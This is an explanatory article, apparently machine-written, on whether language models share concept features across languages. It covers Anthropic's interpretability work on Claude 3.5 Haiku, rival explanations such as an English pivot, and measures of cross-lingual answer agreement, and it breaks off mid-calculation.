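# Behavioral tests of the claim that language models share concept features across languages

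## What Anthropic measured inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a piece of writing continues from an enormous amount of text, usually in many languages. The finished model can hold a conversation in dozens of languages, but it is not obvious how. It might store words and facts separately for each language, so that what it learned about chemistry from French text plays no part in its answers in Chinese. Or it might convert a question from any language into a common internal form, find the answer in that form, and put the answer into the language of the question. The difference matters to people who use these models in languages other than English, because a model that stored facts separately could not use a fact found only in English text to answer a question in Chinese.

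In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model it had released the previous October. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that Haiku represents many concepts with the same internal components in English, French and Chinese, and that it shares more of these components between languages than a smaller model does.

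Only Anthropic could make these measurements, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model. Outsiders can send it text and read its replies, but they cannot access its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity.

### Features and feature dictionaries

A language model processes text in layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer many simple units called neurons become more or less active. A typical neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated, probably in part because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

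Researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit, extracted from the model's internal activity, that responds to one recognizable thing, such as the idea of smallness or the opening of a quotation in French. To find features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's activity while keeping only a few of its own parts active at any moment. The set of features this network learns is called a feature dictionary. Anthropic's team used a cross-layer transcoder, which stands in for the model's neurons across all layers, and their dictionary held 30 million features. The team labeled features by reading passages that activated them, so the labels are human judgments.

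Lindsey and colleagues used the dictionary to draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which is a diagram of the active features and how strongly each one affects the others and the output. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers pruned the weaker parts and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The dictionary also reproduces the original model imperfectly, and the graph represents the discrepancy with uninterpretable "error nodes". The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. They test it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

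### The opposite of "small"

The main case study used three prompts with the same meaning, in English, French and Chinese, to elicit the opposite of "small". The three graphs were very similar, and the researchers describe the computation as having three parts: an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language.

At the token for "small" ("petit" in French, "小" in Chinese), features in the early layers respond to the size aspect of the word. At the last token of the prompt, features in the middle layers indicate that an antonym should come next. Together these activate features that the researchers labeled "say large". A separate group of features detects the language of the text from cues such as the style of the opening quotation mark, and steers the output toward the right word in that language.

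If this description is correct, the researchers should be able to replace one part without changing the other two. They tried this with each part in turn.

Anthropic's researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. From an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small", they collected a group of synonym features at about the same depth as the antonym features. They then suppressed the antonym features in each of the three original prompts and substituted the synonym features. The model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features weakened, while features earlier in the chain did not change.

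To change the operand, Anthropic's researchers replaced the size features at the "small" token with heat features from an English prompt about the word "hot". The model produced the opposite of "hot", again in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one.

The last swap was in the first few layers, where the researchers replaced the features that detect the language of the context with those for another language. The model still gave the antonym of "small", but in the new language.

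The first two swaps are more informative because the replacement features came from English prompts. If the model had wholly separate machinery for French, with its own antonym and synonym features, inserting the English synonym features into the French computation should have had no sensible effect, or perhaps have produced an English word. The model instead produced a correct French synonym, which is hard to explain unless the French computation uses the same features. The model could also be converting French into something like English first, and the swaps alone don't rule that out.

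To make the first swap work, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the synonym features to six times their activity in the synonym prompt, a level they call unnatural. The swap began to take effect at about four times their activity in that prompt. This threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages, which supports a common mechanism. The need for such high activity suggests that the chosen features carry only some of the information about the operation, and that the rest travels through parts of the model the swap didn't change.

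The graphs also show that the antonym features are connected to the "say large" features without showing how. The link seems to run through attention, the part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. The antonym features appear to change which positions attention draws information from, and the transcoder does not model this. The researchers give this as a concrete example of a weakness in their method.

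The groups that the researchers classed as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. The counts differ because a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer, and pruning removes features whose contribution is small. So most of these features were active on every prompt, but the selection that contributed substantially to the answer was rather different each time. Because both figures cover only features already sorted into multilingual groups, they don't show what share of all Claude 3.5 Haiku's features are independent of language. A sample of 27 features from one question would also be a poor basis for estimating that share.

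English also had an advantage over French and Chinese. The "say large" features often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features specific to one word in one language. The features for English quotation marks worked indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output. They place this conclusion between earlier findings of language-neutral features and those of Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025). *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English.

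The antonym study also can't be assumed to be typical. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs and concede that what their tools can detect biases the selection. The swaps show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use shared features for a simple question about word meaning, but not how often it does so.

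### The test on translated paragraphs

To address the question of frequency, the researchers ran a second, broader test that needed no graphs. They had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature that became active anywhere in the text, then calculated feature overlap for each pair of languages at each layer of the model.

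Feature overlap is the number of features active on both of two texts, divided by the number active on at least one of them. Statisticians know this ratio as intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English paragraph activates 10 features, its French translation activates 8, and 6 features are active in both. Then 12 different features are active in total (10 + 8 − 6), and the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. The overlap ranges from 0, when the sets share no features, to 1, when they are identical.

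Some features may respond to almost any paragraph of ordinary prose, so a value of 0.5 is weak evidence of shared meaning by itself. The researchers therefore calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline, and took the difference between the two values as the evidence for shared meaning. If the English paragraph above shared only 2 features with an unrelated French paragraph that also activated 8, the baseline overlap would be 2/16, or 0.125.

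Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle were much less so. We would expect this pattern if the early layers turn words into concepts and the late layers turn concepts back into words. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the measurement on an unnamed smaller Anthropic model and found less overlap. The difference between the two models was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. English and French share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so some of their overlap could come from similar spelling. Similar spelling can't explain overlap with Chinese, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement on the Chinese pairs is the most persuasive part of the result.

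The test is biased toward underestimating sharing between languages. A feature dictionary may divide one concept among several features. If two features do the same job, one mostly in English and the other mostly in French, the test counts them as a failure to share. The researchers therefore describe the generalization they detect as a lower bound.

Other aspects of the design could raise the figure. The measure ignores how strongly or how often a feature is active, so a feature that responds faintly to one token counts as much as one that is active throughout. Claude produced the translations, and a machine translation may follow the structure of its original more closely than text a French or Chinese author would write. Comparing the two models is also difficult because each needs its own dictionary. If one dictionary divided concepts more finely than the other, overlap would differ even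 if the underlying models were alike. A comparison of two models can show only that one shares more than the other. Testing whether sharing rises steadily with size requires more than two models.

### What the announcement added

The most often repeated figure, that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model, comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the public announcement released the same day as the paper. Where the paper describes this test, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku shows "a higher degree of generalization" than the smaller model. The announcement doesn't give the two proportions, so the figure is best taken as a comparison of these two models, not a measure of how much either one shares. A rise from 5% to 11% would fit the description, and so would a rise from 40%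 to 85%, though these would be very different models.

The announcement's interpretation is also bolder, though still somewhat hedged. Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes" works in a conceptual space shared between languages, which suggests a kind of universal "language of thought". It also suggested that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when speaking another.

This last step goes beyond the experiments. The antonym study concerns the meaning of common words, which appear often in the model's training data in all three languages. The paragraph test records which features activate while the model processes a given text. Neither involves teaching the model a fact in one language and asking for it in another. A model could have a single feature for "river" and still store its knowledge of which river runs through which city in a form that works better in some languages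 than in others. Shared concept features make it more plausible that facts transfer between languages, but this needs to be tested separately.

### The 2026 follow-up

Anthropic returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about something else. The researchers mostly studied a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand text samples, to produce that token now or later. Applied to the middle of a computation, it returns a ranked list of words. The researchers argue that these directions form a small "workspace" that the model uses for reporting and flexible reasoning.

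One of their examples repeats the earlier question in Chinese, asking for the antonym of 小 ("small"). Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"). In the intermediate layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long") instead. They write that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately tracks which language to translate into.

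This may still be consistent with the 2025 position that the middle layers use multilingual features, because the lens can describe internal activity only by naming tokens. If a language-neutral representation of largeness promoted "big" slightly more than 大, which is roughly what the 2025 paper found for the "say large" features, the lens would list it as "big". The result confirms that directions with English names help produce a Chinese answer, but it cannot settle whether those directions are specific to English.

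A second experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 has at least two representations of a text's language, one for writing in it and one for answering questions about it, rather than a single one that can be replaced. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. In the 2025 study, by contrast, swapping the early language-detection features did change the language of the output.

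The 2026 paper does not settle the question of size. The researchers say they do not know how the workspace scales, and in any case the workspace is a different quantity from feature overlap.

In a plain-language post on the research, Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the workspace. If so, the English words that the lens finds while the model produces a Chinese antonym reveal little about how it retrieves a capital city or a date of birth. The paper's results are more mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace in Sonnet 4.5, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself, its score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its workspace intact. Its translation performance fell similarly. Producing a fact unaided seems to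 depend on the workspace more than picking it from a list does, so the form of a question may affect what a test of multilingual knowledge measures.

### What outsiders can repeat

No one outside Anthropic can repeat the central measurements on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because training a dictionary, swapping features and calculating overlap all require access to the model's internal activity. The comparison with the smaller model also requires access to that model, which Anthropic has not publicly identified. Readers can explore the attribution graphs Anthropic published with the paper but cannot generate graphs for their own prompts.

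Even the model's ordinary behavior is now largely unavailable for testing. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own platforms on February 19, 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Amazon and Google set separate schedules for the versions they operate. Sonnet 4.5, the main subject of the 2026 paper, is due to be retired on November 30, 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them, and says that it preserves the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

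Outside researchers can use similar methods on models whose internals they can access. Gurnee and colleagues released code for the Jacobian lens, and a public website runs it on open models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of dictionary to models they had trained themselves and found highly similar features across languages. For closed models still in service, outsiders can study only the answers. They can ask the same question in many languages and compare the replies, including the wrong ones. Where a developer permits further training, they can also teach the model a new fact in one language and ask for it in another.

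## Rival explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a closed model names the same capital city whether the question is in French or in Chinese. Shared features would produce matching answers, but so would several other mechanisms, including some in which the two languages share nothing inside the model. How strongly a match supports shared features depends on what each explanation predicts.

The shared-concept account holds that a model uses one language-independent representation of a concept or fact for every language. On this account, a model asked a factual question in French first converts the wording into a representation of the subject and the property being asked about. It then retrieves the answer through an association that it stores once for all languages, and puts the answer into French. Only the retrieval step has to be the same in every language.

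The account doesn't predict perfect agreement across languages, because a model can misread the question or make a mistake writing the answer in one language and not in another. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) measured how much a change of language can lower scores when the prompt contains the necessary facts. They used questions that require combining two documents, discarded those that the models could answer without both, and varied the language of the documents. On English questions, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B scored 56.1 out of 100 with English documents and 48.6 when the document containing the answer was in another language. The score counts matching words, so loose translation of the answers may explain part of the drop. Even so, the result suggests that a model that fails a question in Chinese may have the fact but be unable to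 use it in that language.

On the shared-concept account, a model should give the same answers in any two languages it handles well. A fact researchers teach it in one language should be available in the others, because the model would store it only once. If the stored association is wrong, the model should give the same wrong answer in every language.

### Separate copies

The separate-copies account holds that the model stores a fact once per language, and that the copies agree because the training texts agree. This requires texts in many languages to state the same facts, which machine translation has made common. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that web content is often translated into many languages, and that the poor quality of the translations suggests machines made them. Such translations make up a large fraction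 of all web text in languages with little content of their own.

Developers can also produce the copies deliberately. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses English web documents and their machine translations, with about 150 billion tokens available per language. Developers usually sample a document and its translation independently, so a model can train on a statement about a river in English and, much later, on the same statement in Swahili, with nothing to mark the two as equivalent.

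In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that common English training sets also contained text in other languages. Even a share below 1% came to hundreds of millions of tokens, and models did better in a language the more of it they had been trained on. So even when a developer describes the training data as English, an experimenter can't assume that a given fact appeared in it only in English.

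Cross-language ability might also come from training documents that contain two languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small models from scratch on English and one other European language, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed languages. Without those documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 14% of those removed, brought it back to 20.2. Removing all the mixed-language documents lowered scores on question answering across languages by only about 10%, and changed scores on understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

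Side-by-side text therefore seems to matter a great deal for translation and much less for other tasks. But the filter removed only documents that mixed languages. An English page and its French translation could both stay in the training set as separate documents, so the models could still have learned one copy from each. The question-answering tests also supplied the relevant passage, so they measured reading across languages, not recall.

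Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that a model connects languages even when it sees them in separate documents during training. They measured how much easier a passage became to predict when the model also had the corresponding sentences in the other language, and subtracted the effect of adding unrelated text. A model trained on independently sampled English and French documents gained 0.72 to 0.87 nats per token, meaning it assigned the correct tokens more than twice the probability on average. Models trained on data that included each document joined to its translation gained 1.00 to 1.32. The first model's gain is hard to reconcile with two wholly isolated languages. But the test again concerns text in the prompt, so the same model could still store a separate copy in each language of a fact it has to recall from training.

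If a model stores a separate copy of each fact for each language, its answers in two languages should agree on facts that texts in both languages cover, and disagree more often on facts that only one language covers. A fact newly taught in one language should not transfer to the other at all, because the model has no copy of it in the second language. Identical wrong answers should be rare unless both sets of texts repeat the mistake. Machine translation complicates this last prediction, since it copies a page's errors along with its facts.

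### An English pivot

According to the English-pivot account, the model converts other languages into mainly English representations, works with those, and converts the result back. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English. They used prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur" ("flower"). They then used the logit lens, which applies to earlier layers the operation that normally turns the last layer's activity into a word.

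In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern held in all three sizes of Llama-2, both for translation and for filling in a missing word.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English", which would be enough to make the lens show "flower" first. They don't conclude that the model translates through English, although the result looks like that. Much of the model's activity in the middle layers lay in directions that barely affect the next word, so it contained far more than an English word.

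Schut and colleagues defend a stronger version. They objected that the earlier work had studied single words. In their own tests, four open models wrote whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and they checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in two of the models, words such as articles and prepositions seldom did. Mandarin gives the clearest comparison, because some Dutch and German words have the same spelling as their English equivalents. The share of Mandarin words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four.

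Schut and colleagues also added directions to the models' internal activity to push the text toward a chosen topic. Directions computed from English sentences worked best, even better than those computed from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the representation were universal, directions from every language would work about equally well. But English directions could also work best with a shared representation, because the models perform best in English and English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

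Another of their experiments fits the shared-concept account just as well. They blended the models' internal activity for the same question about a capital city in two languages, such as English and Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages alone, as it should if the fact and the language are largely separable. The models tended to answer in English, though.

A shared representation can form without English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features became more multilingual toward the middle layers and less so toward the end, as in their models trained mostly on English. They accept that models dominated by English may still favor it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could be an example, since Anthropic found that it has multilingual features with English as the default output.

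A model that pivots through English would behave much like one with shared concepts. Its answers would agree across languages, new facts learned in one language would transfer to others, and a mistake in its English representation would reappear in every language. Answers in two non-English languages should agree with each other less often than either agrees with English, because their agreement depends on two conversions instead of one. If French and Chinese each preserved the English answer 90% of the time (an invented figure), and their failures were independent, both would preserve it about 81% of the time. But a model with shared concepts could show the same pattern if it read English better than the other languages.

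Distinctions that English does not make might be more revealing. French uses "fleuve" for a river that reaches the sea and "rivière" for one that joins another river. A model that reduced both to the English word "river" should confuse them, while a model whose concepts only lean toward English might not.

### Names, spelling and script

A model can also transfer a fact between languages through shared spelling alone. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a model that has learned to associate the two strings from English text can use the association in French without any representation of a country or a capital.

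In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, on 1,197 factual questions in 12 languages at many points during training. A language's script seems to have mattered more than its ancestry for how long the model's accuracy kept improving. Accuracy leveled off early in Arabic, Japanese and Korean but kept improving in French, Spanish and Catalan. It also kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and leveled off early in Greek, which is distantly related to English but has its own alphabet.

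An explanation based on spelling predicts agreement and transfer between English and French for "Paris" but not for "Germany", which is "Allemagne" in French. Identical wrong answers should also be common between languages with similar spellings and rare between English and Chinese. Researchers who test only European languages, or only questions about people's names, could easily mistake the effect of similar spelling for a shared concept.

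### Translation in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can hide those steps from users. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* that these models often write the steps in English when the question is in another language. A model can therefore translate a Chinese question into English, recall a fact stored only in English and translate the answer back. This resembles an English pivot, but the model translates in the text it writes, and recalling the fact requires no shared representation.

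Saji and colleagues compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, using open-weight models on two sets of math and science problems. English reasoning was generally more accurate, especially on the harder problems, but it was prone to translation errors. On the easier set, these accounted for 77% of one model's wrong answers in languages with little training text and 30% in well-resourced ones. A different model classified the errors. Neither set tests factual recall, so the percentages may not carry over to questions about capitals or dates.

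If the model translates the question in its written reasoning, agreement and transfer across languages should be high when it can reason before answering and lower when it must answer immediately. Errors made after translation should be the same in every language, while translation errors should vary. An English pivot inside the model would still work when the model must answer immediately, so researchers can use immediate answers to distinguish the two explanations, provided they can be sure no hidden reasoning took place. In Anthropic's antonym experiment, the answer came directly after the prompt, so written translation can't explain that result.

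### Item difficulty and response bias

Agreement can also arise from the test itself, because some questions are easy or hard in every language (item difficulty). In an invented test with two possible answers per question, a model has a 90% chance of being right in each language on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Within each half, its success in one language doesn't affect its success in the other. The model scores 50% in both languages, so someone who knew only those scores would expect its answers to agree half the time. They would actually agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), with nothing shared between the languages.

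Difficulty alone predicts that the model will fail the same questions in both languages. If a question has more than two possible answers, difficulty doesn't predict the same wrong answer in both languages unless one mistake is especially tempting. It also gives no reason to expect a newly invented fact learned in one language to transfer to the other.

Response bias is a model's habit of choosing a certain label, position or form of answer regardless of the question. A model that picked option A whenever it was unsure would give the same wrong answer in every language, as long as the options stayed in the same order. If researchers shuffled four options independently for each language, two wrong choices would match only a third of the time. In a test of transfer, training may make the model repeat the taught answer indiscriminately. Researchers can check for this by asking about subjects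 they did not teach.

### The predictions side by side

The table assumes ordinary versions of the three tests: well-known facts, a new fact taught in one language, and multiple-choice questions with the options in a fixed order. A ≠ marks a prediction that clearly differs from the shared-concept account's. In unmarked cells, the rival explanation and the shared-concept account predict similar results unless researchers add a further check.

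| Explanation | Agreement on facts | Transfer of a newly taught fact | Identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | High in languages the model handles well | Into every language the model handles well | Common in every pair of languages |
| Separate copies | High if texts in both languages cover the fact | ≠ None | ≠ Rare, unless both sets of texts repeat the error |
| English pivot | High, especially with English | Into every language, probably best from English | Common, usually matching the English answer |
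| Names, spelling and script | ≠ High only where spellings are similar | ≠ Only where spellings are similar | ≠ Common only where spellings are similar |
| Translation in reasoning | High, but lower if the model must answer at once | Yes, but little if the model must answer at once | Common, except where translation caused the error |
| Item difficulty | High, but no higher than difficulty predicts | ≠ None | ≠ Same questions wrong, but often different answers |
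| Response bias | Raised, until researchers shuffle the options | Apparent, but also on subjects never taught | Common, until researchers shuffle the options |

Agreement on well-known facts is the least useful of the three results, because almost every explanation predicts it. Transfer is much better at distinguishing shared concepts from separate copies. None of the three clearly distinguishes shared concepts from an English pivot.

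### How much a result counts

A result supports an account only so far as it is likelier under that account than under its rivals. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the account is true) / P(result, if the rival is true)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives matching answers about capital cities in French and Chinese. This result might have a probability of 0.9 if the model shares concepts across the two languages, and 0.8 if it has separate copies, since texts in both languages list the capitals. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who thought these were the only two possible explanations, and equally likely, should now give shared concepts a probability of about 53%.

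Suppose researchers teach the model a fictional fact in French and it answers correctly in Chinese. If concepts are shared, the probability of this might be 0.6, since the model could fail to use the fact in Chinese for other reasons. If each language has its own copy, it might be 0.1, to allow for lucky guesses and flaws in the test. The ratio is 6, so someone who started at 50% should now give shared concepts a probability of about 86%. Agreement is more probable than transfer if concepts are shared, but transfer is much stronger evidence for sharing because it is improbable if the copies are separate.

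Low agreement would be more informative than high agreement. On the same figures, its probability is 0.1 if concepts are shared and 0.2 if each language has its own copy, so it would halve the odds of sharing. Ten independent high-agreement results, each with a ratio of 1.125, would give a combined ratio of about 3.2, still well below that of the single transfer result. Ten sets of questions about capitals would not be independent, because the same encyclopedias could explain the agreement in all of them.

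The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanation is being tested. If successful transfer has a probability of 0.6 under both shared concepts and an English pivot, the ratio is 1, and the experiment does not help to choose between them.

### Accounts that are true together

A model may store some facts once and others several times, so both accounts could be partly right. Liu and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of storage in OLMo-7B. They counted the training documents in which a fact's subject and answer occurred together. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count (a correlation of 0.93), as we would expect if the model mostly learned each fact from repeated exposure. But the model also answered some questions correctly in languages where the fact was relatively rare, which the researchers attribute mainly to transfer from English. In support,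 they found that when the model answered a question about a rare fact correctly, its internal activity was closer to its activity for the English version than when it answered incorrectly.

The evidence for transfer is weaker than the evidence for frequency. The researchers set the boundary between rare and frequent facts separately for each language, at 12 documents in Spanish but 3,485 in Arabic, so the model could have learned some of the "rare" Arabic facts from Arabic text. Many of the surprising successes also concerned properties with few possible values, such as continent or religion, which are easier to guess. The researchers did not alter the training data to see which facts would disappear, so they could not determine how much each route contributed.

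How much each explanation applies may also vary between layers, since features are most multilingual in the middle of a model, and between languages. Given a French prompt, a model could retrieve a fact learned in English through a similar name, while a Chinese prompt would require another route. A reasoning model might recall a common fact directly in Chinese but translate the question into English for an obscure one.

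Anthropic's claim is one of degree, so it allows for some facts to be shared across languages and others to be stored separately. A single fact therefore can't confirm or refute it, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku stores that fact separately in French and Chinese or transfers it between them. Testing the claim requires estimating how often the model shares facts or concepts between particular languages, and whether a larger model does so more often than a smaller one.

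## Agreement on facts across languages

Researchers usually estimate how often a model shares facts between languages by asking it the same questions in each language and counting the matching answers. A high count alone is weak evidence of sharing. The evidence would be stronger if models agreed more often than their accuracy can explain, or if agreement increased with model size, as feature sharing did in Anthropic's comparison of two models.

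### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is top-answer agreement, the share of questions on which a model's first choice is the same in two languages:

agreement(A, B) = questions with the same first choice in A and B / all questions

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *MUBENCH*, a benchmark in 61 languages. The measure counts any matching answers as agreement, whether they are right or wrong, and ignores lower-ranked answers.

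RankC, short for ranking-based consistency, takes the lower choices into account. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed it for questions with a fixed list of candidate answers, which they ranked by the probability the model gave each one. For a question with N candidates, the score is:

consistency = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_N P_N

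Here P_j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weight w_j is e^(N−j), divided by the sum of these terms so that the weights add up to 1. RankC is the average score over all questions.

The researchers give the example of asking a model for the original language of *The Godfather*. In English the model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian, and in Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top choices match (P₁ = 1), the top two have one candidate in common (P₂ = 0.5), and the top three are the same set (P₃ = 1). With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the RankC score is 0.88. Both first choices are wrong, but this doesn't lower the score because RankC measures only consistency.

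The RankC score expected by chance falls as the number of candidates grows. Two random rankings would score about 0.38 on average with four candidates and about 0.16 with ten. A RankC of 0.4 is therefore well above chance on a ten-candidate test and close to chance on a four-option exam.

A third measure is the probability that a model knows a fact in one language, given that it knows it in another:

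P(right in B | right in A) = questions right in both / questions right in A

*ECLeKTic* (2025) and *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) use this ratio to measure transfer. It leaves out facts the model gets wrong in language A and does not count identical mistakes as transfer. Other researchers divide the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one, which is the same ratio as feature overlap. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compares rankings and also separately measures the right answers and the wrong answers that two languages share.

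The measures can give different figures for the same answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in French and Chinese. It gets 50 right in both, 20 right only in French, 10 right only in Chinese and 20 wrong in both, 8 of them with the same wrong answer. Top-answer agreement is (50 + 8)/100, or 58%. The probability of a correct answer in Chinese, given a correct answer in French, is 50/70, or 71%. The overlap of correct answers is 50/80, or 63%.

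### Whether larger models agree more

Qi and colleagues (2023) concluded that larger models were more accurate but not more consistent across languages. They built BMLAMA, a set of 6,792 fill-in-the-blank facts in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers per question, and tested several open models, including four sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM. Between the smallest BLOOM model (0.56 billion parameters) and the largest (3 billion), average accuracy rose from 21.1% to 26.0%, while the consistency score, RankC, rose only from 23.1% to 25.2%.

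Qi and colleagues suspected that facts spread between languages mainly through shared word fragments, which is the explanation based on names, spelling and script. On a version of the test with 53 languages, the RankC of a language pair correlated more strongly with the share of fragments the two languages had in common (0.61 to 0.65) than with how closely they were related (0.28 to 0.40). For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3B answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related, but these two versions of the question had few fragments in common.

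The result on size is less clear than it looks. RankC was meant to be independent of accuracy, but average RankC and average accuracy have a correlation of about 0.98 across the nine models in the paper's full results. BLOOM's consistency and accuracy rose slightly together. None of the nine models averaged more than 34% accuracy, so the study covered only weak models.

In newer models, agreement across languages clearly increases with size. Han and colleagues put the BMLAMA facts into 61 languages and tested the Gemma-3 family. Top-answer agreement rose from 40.6% at 1 billion parameters to 61.0% at 27 billion. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and the two figures were within 1.3 percentage points of each other at all four sizes.

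Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, found the same with 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 12 open models. They measured how much the correct answers overlapped between languages. For Gemma-3, the overlap rose from 0.51 at 1 billion parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion, while accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73. If answers in different languages had been independent, that increase in accuracy would have raised the overlap from about 0.34 to 0.57, which accounts for 0.23 of the 0.27 increase. At both sizes the overlap is higher than it would be if answers were independent, but this could also be because some facts are easier than others in every language.

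The conditional probability has a similar weakness, as Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* They asked a model each question ten times in each language to get a pass rate. Suppose each question has the same pass rate in both languages, so nothing is lost between them. If the pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the conditional probability is only 2/3, but it approaches 1 as the model gets nearly everything right. A more accurate model can therefore appear to transfer more when it does not.

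To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues fit a line through zero that predicts the pass rate in other languages from the pass rate in the source language. The slope, which they call the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, is 1 if the model does equally well in both. On one test, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B both have slopes of about 0.82, although the conditional probability is 53.5% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the slope for Gemma-3 rose from 0.58 at 1 billion parameters to 0.77 at 27 billion. The researchers conclude that transfer improves with size, but more slowly than raw accuracy suggests.

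Even this score depends somewhat on accuracy. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate, and noise in the source-language rates flattens the fitted line. If a model's true pass rate were 20% on every question in both languages, the slope would be about 0.71 instead of 1. At a true rate of 90%, it would be about 0.99. Some of Gemma-3's improvement may therefore be a measurement artifact.

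### What accuracy and difficulty can produce

MuBench's results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model from 2024, show how often a model's answers can agree across languages without shared concept features. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 12 English benchmarks, and removed a question from every language if its translation into any one of them was poor or culturally unsuitable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 70.0%, and its average agreement over all pairs of languages was 68.4%.

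Two simple cases give a range for comparison. If the answers in two languages were independent, the model would be right in both on 49% of questions and wrong in both on 9%. There are three wrong options, so two random wrong answers match a third of the time:

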